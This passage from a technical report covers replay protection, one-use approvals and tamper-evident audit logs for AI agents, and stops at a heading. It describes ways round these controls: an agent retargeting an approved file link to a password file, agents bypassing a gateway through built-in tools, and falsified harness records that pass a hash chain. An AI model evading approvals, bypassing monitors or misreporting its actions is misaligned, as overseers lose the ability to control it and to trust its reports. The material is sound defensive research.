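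CapLease has to recognise when two requests describe the same action, even if the agent words them differently. It accepted 13.9% of equivalent requests as new without tool-specific rules, and 0.9% with them. Xu and colleagues also built a version that keeps the approval on a server and gives the agent only a reference to it. This version worked equally well, which supports their conclusion that protection comes from the stored state and not from the form of the token.

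### Bounded memory: IPsec's sliding window

An enforcement point can't store every identifier forever. IPsec, a set of standards for protecting Internet traffic, avoids this by numbering its packets and recording only the recent numbers. Kent's 2005 standard *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* sets out the rules.

The receiver stores the highest number it has verified and one bit for each of the numbers just below it. The standard recommends a window of 64 packets, and receivers must support at least 32. If the window is 64 and the highest verified number is 1,000, the window covers packets 937 to 1,000.

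| Next packet | Receiver's response |
|---|---|
| 936 or lower | Refuse it, even if it has never arrived before |
| 950, already received | Refuse it |
| 950, not yet received | Accept it and set its bit |
| 1,010 | Accept it and move the window to 947–1,010 |

The receiver moves the window or sets a bit only after verifying the packet's integrity. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forged packet numbered 1,000,000, and the receiver would refuse all genuine packets with lower numbers.

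A window of 64 packets takes only eight bytes, at one bit per packet. FreeBSD now supports windows of almost 2³² packets, which would take about 537 MB. A larger window gives late packets more time to arrive but doesn't improve protection against replay, because the receiver refuses everything older than the window.

This works well for network traffic, where packets usually arrive in nearly the right order and other software can resend a lost one. It is less suitable for payments. If Acme numbered its approvals and one waited an hour for a manager, more than 64 later approvals might go through first, and the service would then refuse the delayed one. The numbering also assumes one sender, and Kent's standard specifies no replay protection for several senders that share a connection.

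Approvals with an expiry time don't need a fixed order. The enforcement point can delete each identifier when its approval expires, because the expiry check will reject any later copy. If Acme issued 10,000 approvals evenly over a day and each lasted five minutes, the enforcement point would hold about 35 identifiers at a time.

### Replay between agents

A system can also refuse repeats when no single company controls all of it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) considers agents with different owners that pass a task along a chain, each doing what it can and sending the remaining work to another agent. A malicious agent could resend an old message to make an honest agent do the same work again.

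The user starts by signing the task, a task identifier, a deadline and a list of agents that may take part. Each later message contains these details, a step number, the names of its sender and recipient, and the hash of the previous message. The sender signs the whole message. Laws and colleagues point out that signatures and hashes alone can't reveal a replay.

Each agent therefore stores the task identifier and step number of every message it accepts, and refuses any later message with the same pair. The agent can delete the pair once the deadline has passed, since it refuses any message that arrives after that. Laws and colleagues conclude that an honest agent executes at most one step for each pair. Their experiments cover 13 attacks but not replay, so this result relies on the proof.

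This protection covers messages between agents. An agent can still accept a message once and then call a payment service twice because the first call timed out, so the payment service has to recognise the repeat.

Each agent also has its own separate memory. Suppose a malicious agent signs two different messages for step 4 of the same task and sends them to two honest agents. Neither has seen step 4 before, so both accept, and the task forks into two branches. An auditor who obtains both messages can prove who caused the fork, because an honest agent would never sign two messages for the same step. If one branch disappears before it reaches the user, the auditor can ask all the permitted agents for their copies. The protocol therefore detects forks but can't prevent them, and Laws and colleagues describe prevention as a fundamental challenge in decentralised systems.

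### ZeroGate, Mandato and an object-bound broker

Enforcement points differ in how precisely they define what an agent may do. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes one for coding agents. The agent runs in an isolated environment and can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, which holds sensitive requests until a person approves them.

| | ZeroGate | Mandato | Commey's broker |
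|---|---|---|---|
| What an approval covers | One exact request | Any call within the signed limits | One request on one particular object |
| Permitted uses | One | Any number, unless there is a quota | One |
| Lifetime | Five minutes in the tests | Set in each mandate | Ten minutes |
| Stored memory of past use | Nonces and quotas | Quotas | Nonces and used approvals |
| Testing | 4,800 file uploads and ten fault tests | None yet | 74 attacks |

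Mandato is the most convenient of the three for routine work because one signature can cover many actions, but this also makes it the weakest against repeats. Racioppi is still building the system and lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open question. If an agent passed parts of its mandate to two others and each had its own counter, the two could together exceed the original quota.

Commey's approvals apply to a particular object because the same name can later refer to a different one. In one test of an earlier version, the agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless certificate, and a reviewer approved the request. The agent then changed the link to point to a file of passwords and keys and presented the approval. The broker accepted it because the approval had never been used and the requested name was the same. The current version checks which file the name leads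 to, both when it requests approval and when the agent uses that approval.

The broker also requires a nonce in every signed request and saves it to disk before accepting the request, so the record survives a restart. This stops another program from replaying the agent's requests. But a compromised agent has its own signing key, so it can repeat an action by signing a new request. Only the one-use approval limits such an agent, and it applies only to actions that need approval.

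A simple list of permitted tools stopped none of Commey's five attacks on the request protocol or six attacks on approvals, while the full system stopped all eleven. Of the 74 attacks overall, two got past the full system, both by sending an access key out through a permitted web address.

Before the broker acts, it writes a signed record of its authorisation, and it doesn't act if that write fails. Afterwards, it writes a second record with the result. If the second write fails, the broker reports an error but can't undo the action. In Commey's tests, the broker didn't force each record onto the disk before continuing, so a power failure could still have erased the record of an action that took place.

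ZeroGate similarly refuses the action if its database transaction fails. Sometimes the database saves the transaction but the confirmation is lost, leaving the pass unusable even though nothing was uploaded. Both designs risk losing a legitimate action to avoid allowing one without a record.

### Other routes to the same action

An enforcement point can refuse only the requests that reach it. Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent systems that still had their own built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model used those tools and never sent a request to the gateway. In one experiment, Commey kept the broker but removed the isolated environment. All ten attacks that bypassed the broker then succeeded, while none did with the isolation in place.

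Racioppi's solution is to make the tools accept connections only from Mandato's proxy. Wang suggests testing this by calling the protected service with the agent's own credentials, and by checking that nothing gets through when the gate is switched off.

The best place to check for a repeated payment is usually the payment service, since every payment goes through it. Acme can't make an outside service add the check, though, so it may have to rely on its own gate and make sure the agent has no other way to pay.

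### Shared memory

Large services run many copies of the same program, often in different regions. If each copy has its own list of spent approvals, an attacker can present the same approval to every copy. Wang acknowledges that ZeroGate has this weakness. Its guarantee covers only processes that share one database on one machine, so two regional databases could each accept the same approval.

Kodathala requires all copies of the gateway to use one store of nonces. If the store is unreachable, the enforcement point must either stop accepting approvals or risk accepting one twice. Another solution is to assign each approval to one region and have the others refuse it. This avoids contacting a distant database for every payment, but the regions need a common rule for what happens if one of them fails.

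Restoring an old backup can also make spent approvals look unused. The guarantees of ZeroGate and CapLease both assume that the enforcement point's own memory is never rolled back in this way. Short expiry times limit the damage. If approvals last five minutes and the backup is an hour old, Acme's restored list is missing an hour of spent approvals, but only those issued in the last five minutes are still valid. The service could let these expire by waiting five minutes after a restore before accepting any approvals. Commey's broker applies a related rule after a restart and refuses requests that the agent signed before the broker started.

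### Recording refusals

If the payment service refuses a repeat, the bank statement shows one payment, just as it would if nobody had tried to pay twice. An outsider therefore can't tell from the statement whether the check works or whether someone has been trying to replay Acme's approvals.

Several designs record refusals as well as actions. Kent's standard treats a failed replay check as an event for the audit log, and recommends recording the time, the addresses and the packet's number. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, each refusal produces a signed record with the approval's identifier, the nonce, the check that failed and the reason. Mandato records both permitted and refused calls.

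Like any signed records, these can be trusted only if their signer is honest. ZeroGate stores its receipt before the upload begins, so the receipt records permission but doesn't prove that the upload happened. In Wang's test system, the service that performs the upload checks that the receipt matches the pass but has no access to the gate's database, so anyone with the service's access credential could invent a matching receipt without going through the gate.

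## What detection is worth when the log's writer is not trusted

Hash chains and external indexes are good at detecting copied records, but someone with the gateway's signing key doesn't need to copy any. They can sign a new record of a payment that never happened, with a fresh identifier and the correct link to the previous record, or leave a real payment out of the log. In either case, the chain verifies and the index shows no duplicate.

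| Adversary | What a valid chain can hide | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can copy or edit the log but can't sign | A shortened log, or a whole session presented twice | A saved chain head, or an index covering all sessions |
| Someone with a stolen signing key | False new records, and old records rewritten and signed again | Another party's record of the same events, or, for old records, a head saved before the theft |
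| The company that runs the signer | All of the above, and actions it never recorded | Another party's record of the same events |

### After a key theft

Sahu warns that the private key "signs whatever it is given". An intruder who can run code with the signer's privileges can use the key without copying it. Keeping the key in a security chip therefore prevents its theft but not its misuse while the intruder is on the machine.

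When Acme discovers that its signing key was stolen, it has to decide which records it can still trust. The records' own timestamps don't help, since the thief can sign any date. Sahu suggests getting timestamp tokens for chain heads from an outside authority. If Acme got a token for a chain head on Monday night and the thief took the key on Tuesday, every record up to that head is older than the theft. Later records may be genuine or false, and Acme can't tell which from their signatures.

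### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every event that should have an entry has one. Zhao proves that integrity cannot establish completeness.

The proof concerns claims such as "a person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March". An auditor applies a rule to certain records to classify the claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it yields "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records.

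By the same-records lemma, if two worlds give a rule identical records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in each. The rule must return the same answer in both because the records are identical, and "supported" would be wrong in one world and "contradicted" in the other.

Suppose an agent sends emails a and b with approval and logs both. If it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log, the log is the same as if c had never been sent. An auditor who reads only the log therefore can't conclude that every email the agent sent was approved.

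Zhao then extends this to any log. If, in every world, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records that the rule reads, a sound rule never answers "supported". If the claim is false, that answer would be wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have taken a forbidden action and left it out of its log. The claim would then be false, but the log and the independent records would be the same, so the lemma applies.

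Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints can't detect an action that the company never logged, because they depend only on the entries it submits. If the company logs emails a and b but leaves out email c, a witness that saves the chain head after b gets the same head as if the agent had never sent c. Even an honest witness that checks after every record can show only that the log still contains its earlier entries.

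In Zhao's constructed case, the mail gateway's log shows four emails, but the verified log shows only three. The gateway's log doesn't explain the difference. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the verified log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server that issues approvals has no approval for this email. Zhao therefore calls the email undecidable until another record, such as the identifier of the program that sent it, shows who was responsible.

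Such a claim is easier to disprove than to support. In the same case, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a user clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the approval server's complete log contained no approval. That one email disproves the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor would need independent evidence covering every email.

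### Testing the model's assumptions

Zhao assumes that the company may leave out actions but never records one that didn't happen. Zhao also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside the company's control and accurately record whatever passes through them.

The assumption that nobody invents records fails when someone steals the key. It also rules out duplicate entries, since a second record of a single £500 payment describes a payment that didn't happen. Dropping the assumption lets us apply the same reasoning to duplicates, though it doesn't make the log more reliable. If the gateway signs two payment records, Acme may have paid twice, or it may have paid once and the gateway signed the second record falsely. If the logs are identical in both cases, an auditor can't tell from them how many payments Acme made.

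Evidence against the company is also weaker without this assumption. A thief could sign a record of a forbidden email to frame the company, so an auditor would need the gateway's log to confirm that the agent sent the email.

The independence assumption is also hard to meet. In Zhao's case, different teams export the three logs, but all the teams work for the same firm, and a senior manager might be able to get more than one log changed. Records can also disappear by accident. In the same case, a storage migration lost an hour of approval records, which leaves another email undecidable. The gateway also can't record an email that bypasses it. Zhao notes that the corollaries give necessary but not sufficient conditions.

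A log can be incomplete even when its writer is honest. *No Decision Without a Record* tested a service that decides whether agents' calls may proceed. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed each record before storing it on disk. Database crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still verified. The clients' lists revealed the gaps. The normal version, which waits for the disk write before confirming, lost no delivered decisions in 70 runs with 155,946 requests.

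### The Hearsay experiments

Zhao's case is invented. The main experimental evidence comes from Dai and colleagues' *Hearsay* benchmark, which tests the records written by harnesses, the software that runs an agent's model and calls tools for it.

Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each attempted fourteen coding tasks twice with an Anthropic model and twice with a DeepSeek model, for 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses also completed a total of 84 runs with an OpenAI model.

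A separate program kept its own log, called the ledger, of every message between the harness and the model. It also logged the processes that started and the files that changed. One check searched the ledger for messages missing from the harness's record, and a reverse check searched the record for material missing from the ledger.

Zhao cites a test in which the ledger flagged all 28 of the falsified aider records that aider's own hash chain had accepted. The chain accepted them because aider calculated the hashes from the false records. The test was easy for the ledger because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They then tested the checks on altered records read one at a time, without the originals for comparison.

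| Test of the ledger | False or altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its record during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| OpenAI-model runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the middle row makes the reverse check look better than it is. Harnesses legitimately write some text that they never send to the model, so the check needs a list of exceptions. With only the exceptions named beforehand, it flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The last row is stronger evidence because the researchers fixed every exception before the runs began. The rules were still strict enough for the check to flag all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with ledgers from different tasks.

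The ledger also exposed SWE-agent's unsaved replies. Across all three sets of runs, 33 of 365 unaltered records contained errors or omissions that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 were SWE-agent's.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking the ledger. One AI model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of unaltered ones. Twenty volunteers, with each record decided by a majority of three, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

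#### What the ledger missed

A ledger of messages can contain false statements. In 11 runs, the researchers made a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the harness's own record. The model's messages then agreed with the false record. The ledger exposed all 11 cases because it also contained the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. There were no false alarms in 14 control runs.

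For a payment, the equivalent evidence would come from the bank. A ledger on Acme's machine could show that the payment program ran, but not that the money moved.

The person who runs the ledger could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 OpenAI-model runs, and every copy matched the ledger. In later tests with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so the rest had no outside check. The experiments used coding tasks of up to seven minutes and a single operator, so they don't show how well the method would work for a payment agent that runs for months.

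### The reply from the chain's defenders

Sahu accepts that the format can't support the claim that "this log shows everything the agent did", but says in the draft that it does support the claim that "this log has not been altered since it was written". The second claim is slightly too strong, because a key holder can rewrite records, and anyone can cut records from the end, without making the chain invalid. A valid chain shows only that nobody without the key has changed the records presented, or inserted or removed any before the last one.

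*AuditWeave* likewise assumes that the software records events honestly and that nobody recomputes the whole chain. In tests under those assumptions, it detected all 2,000 random changes, including edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings.

Signing each record limits undetectable forgery to people and programs that can use the key. At Acme, this would exclude a storage administrator, a backup contractor and anyone who receives a copy of the log. An employee trying to hide a £500 theft is more likely to have access to the file than to the gateway's key.

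A signed chain also helps explain a discrepancy. Suppose the mail gateway recorded three emails and the agent's log is missing the middle one. Deleting that entry would have broken the chain, and only someone with the signing key could have repaired it. If the chain is intact, either the signer never recorded the email or someone with the key rewrote the log. Without a signed chain, an investigator would have to suspect everyone who could edit the file.

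The reply is weaker when the reader distrusts the company itself. Sahu's stated aim is a record that people can check without trusting its provider. But if Acme runs the signer, they still have to trust Acme to record every action truthfully and not to rewrite the log later. A witness can expose later rewriting, but it can't show that the original entries were true or complete.

### Separate recorders and separate keys

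An agent that does not hold the signing key cannot sign false records itself. Sharif's draft defines five trust levels. It allows agents to record their own actions at the lowest two and recommends an independent recorder with its own key from the third level up. Sharif argues that such a recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records".

In the £500 payment example, the gateway that writes the records has the address `enforcement.acme.example`, so it appears to belong to Acme. It is independent of the agent but not of the company, which may have a reason to hide a payment.

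Sharif's draft is also inconsistent about which key to use, because its verification procedure checks every signature with the agent's public key. A verifier that followed this procedure would reject genuine records that the gateway signed. The verifier needs to check each record with the public key of the component that signed it.

Sharif also suggests keeping records in two places, a searchable database and an append-only store run by someone else, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. Comparing them hourly or daily would show whether someone had changed or lost records in one store. But the same recorder supplies both stores, so a payment that the gateway never recorded would be missing from both, and detecting the omission would require records from a second writer.

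The two writers also need separate credentials. In the early *Hearsay* runs, the programs that wrote the ledger shared one database account, and the harness had access to its login details. A dishonest harness could have forged entries from the outside observer, although none did. For the 84 OpenAI-model runs, Dai and colleagues used separate accounts and made the logging program the harness's only route to the network. Similarly, if Acme's gateway and payment service signed with the same key, anyone who stole it could falsify both logs.

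Zhao recommends that companies name a second writer for each type of consequential action and regularly compare its records with the agent's. In Figuera's Sello, the service that receives the call is the second writer. For Acme's payments, the bank already keeps suitable records.

### What comparing two logs shows about a duplicate

To compare Acme's log with its bank statement, an auditor looks for the bank's entry for each payment in the log, then looks for Acme's record of each payment on the statement. The auditor has to match the entries one to one, because a duplicate record and a missing record of the same amount would cancel out in a comparison of totals.

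| Acme's log | Bank statement | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two records | One payment | A copied or false record, or a second payment that failed or hasn't appeared yet |
| One record | Two payments | A replayed approval or a retry that bypassed the gateway, or a missing record |
| No record | One payment | A payment outside the gateway, or a missing record |
| Two records | Two payments | Two intended payments, or an unwanted repeat that both sides recorded |

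The *Hearsay* experiments show why one-to-one matching matters. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their checking rules and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 reused genuine text from the run, and the original check accepted every one because it tested only whether the ledger contained that text. A stricter check lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record. After a repair between the two test rounds, it caught all 50 falsehoods in the second round.

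One-to-one matching works only if the second log keeps repeated events. An early version of the ledger stored identical tool results only once, so the stricter check wrongly flagged 21 of 28 unaltered cline records. When the researchers restored the repeats, the number of false flags fell to seven. The repaired check still allows an identical tool result to appear twice, since harnesses may legitimately store it twice. That exception would be risky in a payment log, where the copied entry might be the tool's message that a payment succeeded.

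The records also need enough detail for an auditor to match them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording an action from recording enough information to reconstruct it. If Acme's log records only that the agent called the payment service, an auditor can't tell which of two £500 bank entries the call corresponds to. A payment reference in both logs would solve this.

Software can also produce duplicate records when nobody has replayed anything. In *No Decision Without a Record*, the client software waited two seconds for a decision. If none arrived, it let some agents' calls proceed and recorded that there had been no decision. When the decision service was only slow, it finished later and wrote its own record, which left two records for each of 65 calls.

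The service's log also contained 4,548 decisions that reached the client after its deadline. An auditor should therefore expect some approvals to have no matching payment.

Two logs can also both record a payment that nobody wanted. If an agent retries a payment through the gateway and the bank accepts both requests, Acme's log and the bank statement will each show two payments. The auditor must then compare the payments with the approvals. If the only approval covers a single payment, the second payment was a repeat. If there are two approvals, the auditor must find out whether the approver intended to pay twice or approved the same payment again after a lost confirmation.

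## When an alarm after the fact is enough, and what earlier checks cost

Comparing Acme's log with its bank statement can reveal a second £500 payment, but by then the money has moved. How much this matters depends on how many replays can happen before someone notices and whether Acme can reverse the payments. Checking for repeats before each payment and refusing them avoids the damage, but it delays every payment and sometimes blocks a legitimate one.

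### The exposure window

The exposure window, during which replays can continue unnoticed, is the time a record takes to reach the index or witness plus the time until someone checks it there.

Suppose the payment service again accepts signed approvals as orders to pay and doesn't look for repeats. It sends a record of each payment to an outside index, and a program regularly searches the index for approvals that the service has accepted twice. An attacker with a copy of one £500 approval presents it once a minute. Before the alarm, Acme can lose up to:

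`amount × replays per minute × exposure window in minutes`

| Time to reach the index | Time between checks | Exposure window | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | £2,500 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | £5,000 |
| Almost none | 1 hour | 1 hour | £30,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 65 minutes | £32,500 |
| 5 minutes | 1 day | 24 hours and 5 minutes | £722,500 |

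The five-minute delay is the longest Emirdag's profile allows between capturing and registering a record. The delay doubles the loss if the program checks every five minutes, but makes little difference if the program checks once a day. Acme therefore gains little from checking much more often than records arrive.

These figures are worst cases. If records arrive immediately and the attack starts at a random moment, the average loss is about half the maximum, or £15,000 with hourly checks. But an employee who knows the schedule can start just after a check and cause close to the maximum loss.

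A faster attacker can cancel out the benefit of frequent checks. At one replay a second, Acme could lose £150,000 in five minutes. A daily payment limit or a short expiry time is more reliable because it doesn't depend on noticing the attack. If the service enforces a five-minute expiry on the approval, the attacker in the table can take at most £2,500, even if checks run only once a day.

More frequent checks also can't prevent the loss from a single replay. Someone who replays a £500,000 approval once takes the whole amount before any alarm, although an early alarm improves the chance of getting it back. The calculation assumes the alarm stops the attack immediately. If the alarm goes off at 3 a.m. and nobody blocks the approval until 9 a.m., the attacker has another six hours to replay it.

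### Whether Acme can undo the damage

A copied payment record in Acme's log does no harm until someone relies on the log. The accountants can search for duplicates just before they add up the month's payments, so a check weeks after the copying is early enough. Staff can also easily fix a duplicate support ticket by closing it.

Changing a setting back is just as easy, but it doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If someone replays an old order that raises the agent's spending limit, Acme can lower the limit again, but the agent may already have spent the extra money.

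Repeating a deletion often does nothing because the file is already gone. But an order to empty a folder, replayed a month later, could delete a month of new work, and Acme can restore only what is in its backups.

Replayed messages are harder to put right because nobody can make the recipient forget them. A second copy of an invoice reminder is a minor nuisance, but a replay of last week's message cancelling a delivery could make a customer send staff home today.

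A payment becomes final when it settles, so an alarm can prevent the loss from a repeat only if the exposure window and the response time are together shorter than the time to settlement. If Acme's bank holds payments until the evening, an hourly check usually leaves time to cancel a repeat. If the payment settles within seconds, even a check every five minutes is too late, and Acme has to ask the recipient for a refund.

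### AuthGuard-R's choice of interval

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies different intervals to different levels of risk. The system controls robots that follow a language model's plans. An operator signs a mission, such as taking medicine from a pharmacy to a nurses' station before 14:30. One gate then checks every action the model proposes against the signed mission, and another checks whether the action is physically safe.

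The authorisation gate adds each decision to a hash chain and periodically signs the chain head or registers it with an outside service, a step Chepuri and Srivastava call anchoring. The longer the interval between anchors, the more recent history could disappear without immediate detection. They suggest anchoring after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

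Anchoring controls only the first part of the exposure window, which stays open until someone compares the log with the anchor. Anchoring works best when another party keeps the anchor, since an intruder could swap a signed head stored with the log for an older one.

Chepuri and Srivastava use a gate to stop replayed missions, rather than relying on late detection. The gate keeps a registry of missions and rejects any that the robot has completed or that the operator has revoked or allowed to expire. They prove that a replay then has no chance of success, provided the registry is correct and never returns to an earlier state.

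The experimental evidence on replay is limited. One of eleven hand-made attacks was a replay, and the gate blocked it. The 240 trials with live models tested false instructions, such as a sign announcing a new destination, rather than replay.

### RuntimeGuard-AI V2: recording before answering

A gate that refuses repeats must keep a record of what it has accepted, and that record must survive a power failure. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured the overhead of a similar guarantee for decision records. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 is a research prototype that applies a policy to requests for an AI system, records each decision and returns a signed receipt.

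The system can answer at once and write the record later, but a crash before the write loses the evidence of a decision that someone may already have acted on. It can instead wait until the record is safely on disk, which delays the answer. According to Beshane, no queue, background task or cryptographic proof removes this trade-off. An earlier RuntimeGuard-AI paper described background recording with cryptographic proofs, but its released prototype did not reproduce the reported performance. Beshane rebuilt the system and dropped the proofs.

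The new version has three ways to write a record:

- In buffered mode, it hands the record to the operating system and answers without waiting for the disk. The signed receipt states that the record is not yet durable.
- With data synchronisation, it waits for the operating system to report that the record's contents are on the disk.
- With full synchronisation, it also waits for the file's metadata, such as its timestamps.

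#### The rule for repeated requests

Every request has an identifier, and the system hashes the request's content. If a request arrives with a known identifier and the same content, the system returns the original decision and rebuilds the original receipt, without writing a second record. If the identifier is known but the content has changed, it refuses the request.

Two identical requests may arrive together, so the system looks up the identifier again after taking the write lock. Only one request can hold this lock at a time.

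This rule handles honest retries much as an idempotency key does, but it prevents only duplicate records. If Acme's software sent £500 every time it received the answer "approved", a replayed request would produce the same answer and a second payment. To prevent this, the payment service would still need a one-use approval or an idempotency key.

#### The test and its results

Beshane tested the three modes and a fourth configuration that checked the policy but kept no record. Each ran with one, four and eight parallel threads and with prompts of 128, 2,048 and 16,384 bytes. The 720 runs, 20 for each combination, were done in random order on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. Each run sent 200 warm-up requests and 1,000 measured ones, and each thread waited for an answer before sending its next request.

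Beshane chose the main comparison in advance, with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes. The figures are medians over the twenty repetitions.

| Mode | Median time per request | Time within which 99% finished | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.94 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 141.9 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
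| Full synchronisation | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower than buffering. Requests spent most of the 16 milliseconds in a queue, because the system writes one record at a time to keep the records in order. The median request took about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight. Throughput stayed near 243 requests a second in each case, so adding threads only made the queue longer.

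The delay is small for Acme, whose 10,000 records a day would need about 41 seconds of disk writing in total. In Sharif's example, the payment call takes 890 milliseconds, so another 4 milliseconds would add less than half a percent. A service with thousands of requests a second would fall behind if it could write only 243 records a second. It could write several records to disk together, but each request would then wait for its batch.

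The system also seals batches of records with a signed Merkle root. Sealing 100 records took about 0.12 milliseconds, and sealing 100,000 took 97 milliseconds. Computing time is therefore no reason to leave records unsealed for hours. Sending each root to an outside witness would add network delays, which Beshane didn't measure.

#### What the prototype leaves out

Beshane's guarantees don't cover a rollback to an older, valid copy of the records. The system's restart checks still pass because every remaining identifier is unique and the numbering has no gaps. If a request is missing from the older copy, a replay of it looks new.

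They also don't cover forks, unless readers compare their copies or use an outside witness. Beshane also excludes:

- requests that bypass the system
- an intruder who replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier's settings together
- the withdrawal of compromised keys
- a guarantee that an action happens exactly once across several machines

The tests used one simple text-matching policy on one computer, with no network delay. The results show the delay from waiting for that computer's disk, which could be very different on other hardware.

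#### The same cost for spent identifiers

An enforcement point that accepts one-use approvals faces the same choice when it marks an identifier as used. A power failure can erase a mark held only in memory, so the enforcement point has to wait until the mark is on disk before sending the payment.

Beshane measured the delay for decision records, so the delay could differ for a payment service that stores lists of spent identifiers. The service could avoid the wait by keeping identifiers in memory and refusing older approvals after a restart, as Commey's broker does with older requests. If approvals last five minutes, this would save a few milliseconds on each payment, but Acme would have to renew up to five minutes' worth of approvals after every crash.

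### Refusal by default

When an enforcement point can't complete its checks, it has to either refuse the action, which engineers call "failing closed", or let it through unchecked. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate refuses ordinary actions if it finds an invalid signature, a missing field or out-of-date information about the robot, or if the registry returns an error. They also warn that if the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the model's proposed action.

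But a fault in the gate, its clock or the network can stop all work. A hospital robot might then deliver medicine late even without an attack. An attacker can also stop work by flooding the gate with requests, an attack that Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs don't cover.

They recommend approving a small set of emergency actions in advance, including stopping, relieving dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for human help. These actions have their own narrow policy, so the robot can make itself safe even when it lacks permission to continue its mission.

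RuntimeGuard-AI V2 also stops if it can't write a record, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering that a later restart would have to hide or reject. Restarting with 100,000 records took just under a second in the tests. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of records, restarting with a year of Acme's records would take about 35 seconds.

During an outage, Acme could let small payments through and refuse large ones. If an attacker replayed a £20 approval once a minute for an hour, Acme would lose about £1,200. It might prefer that risk to leaving every small supplier unpaid. But the exception gives attackers a reason to cause an outage, so Acme would need to limit the total paid during the outage as well as the size of each payment.

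### Blocked retries, storage and privacy

A gate that is too strict can cause the repeats it is supposed to prevent. If the service refuses a legitimate retry without explaining why, the agent may request a new approval, and the supplier gets paid twice. Even RuntimeGuard-AI V2 would refuse a retry if the caller's software had changed any of the hashed content, such as a timestamp.

Clear refusal codes help. Sharif defines nine, including separate codes for a replayed action, a reused nonce and an old timestamp. An agent that receives the replay code should look up the result of the first attempt before asking for a new approval.

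There is little evidence on how often such systems block legitimate work. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate accepted all seven legitimate actions in their hand-made test, but with so few actions, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 35% (at 95% confidence).

Storage is a smaller problem. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year, and that compression reduces archived records to between a tenth and a fifth of their size. Recording each approval before the action adds another record, but storage would still be cheap for most companies.

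Keeping records longer can conflict with privacy. Mission records may reveal sensitive places or contain evidence from a robot's sensors, so Chepuri and Srivastava recommend encrypting the protected fields, restricting access and keeping only what an investigation needs.

Privacy law may also require a company to delete a record's digest from its index early. Sharif's draft tells companies handling erasure requests to look for personal data even in hashed form, so Acme may have to delete a digest while an auditor still holds a copy of the record. That copy would then look new, unless Acme also rejected records of that age.

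### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and events that help people monitor it in use.

Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

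The article doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or repeated records, so it doesn't require replay detection. Article 15 covers cybersecurity separately, and a regulator might expect replay protection under it if a repeated command could endanger a system.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems linked to the product laws in Annex I. An agent that only pays Acme's suppliers would probably not be high-risk.

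The regulation amends Articles 11 and 17 but none between them, so the wording of Article 12 is unchanged. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* has the same main rule with the new dates. In general, a high-risk system already on the market before its start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

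One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Those standards could eventually be more specific about logs than the Act is.

Once the duties apply, providers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024). Sharif's draft recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, but it isn't a reliable guide to the law. Although dated 19 August 2026, it still says the Act applies in full from 2 August 2026. It also wrongly says that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards.

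### What the IETF drafts require

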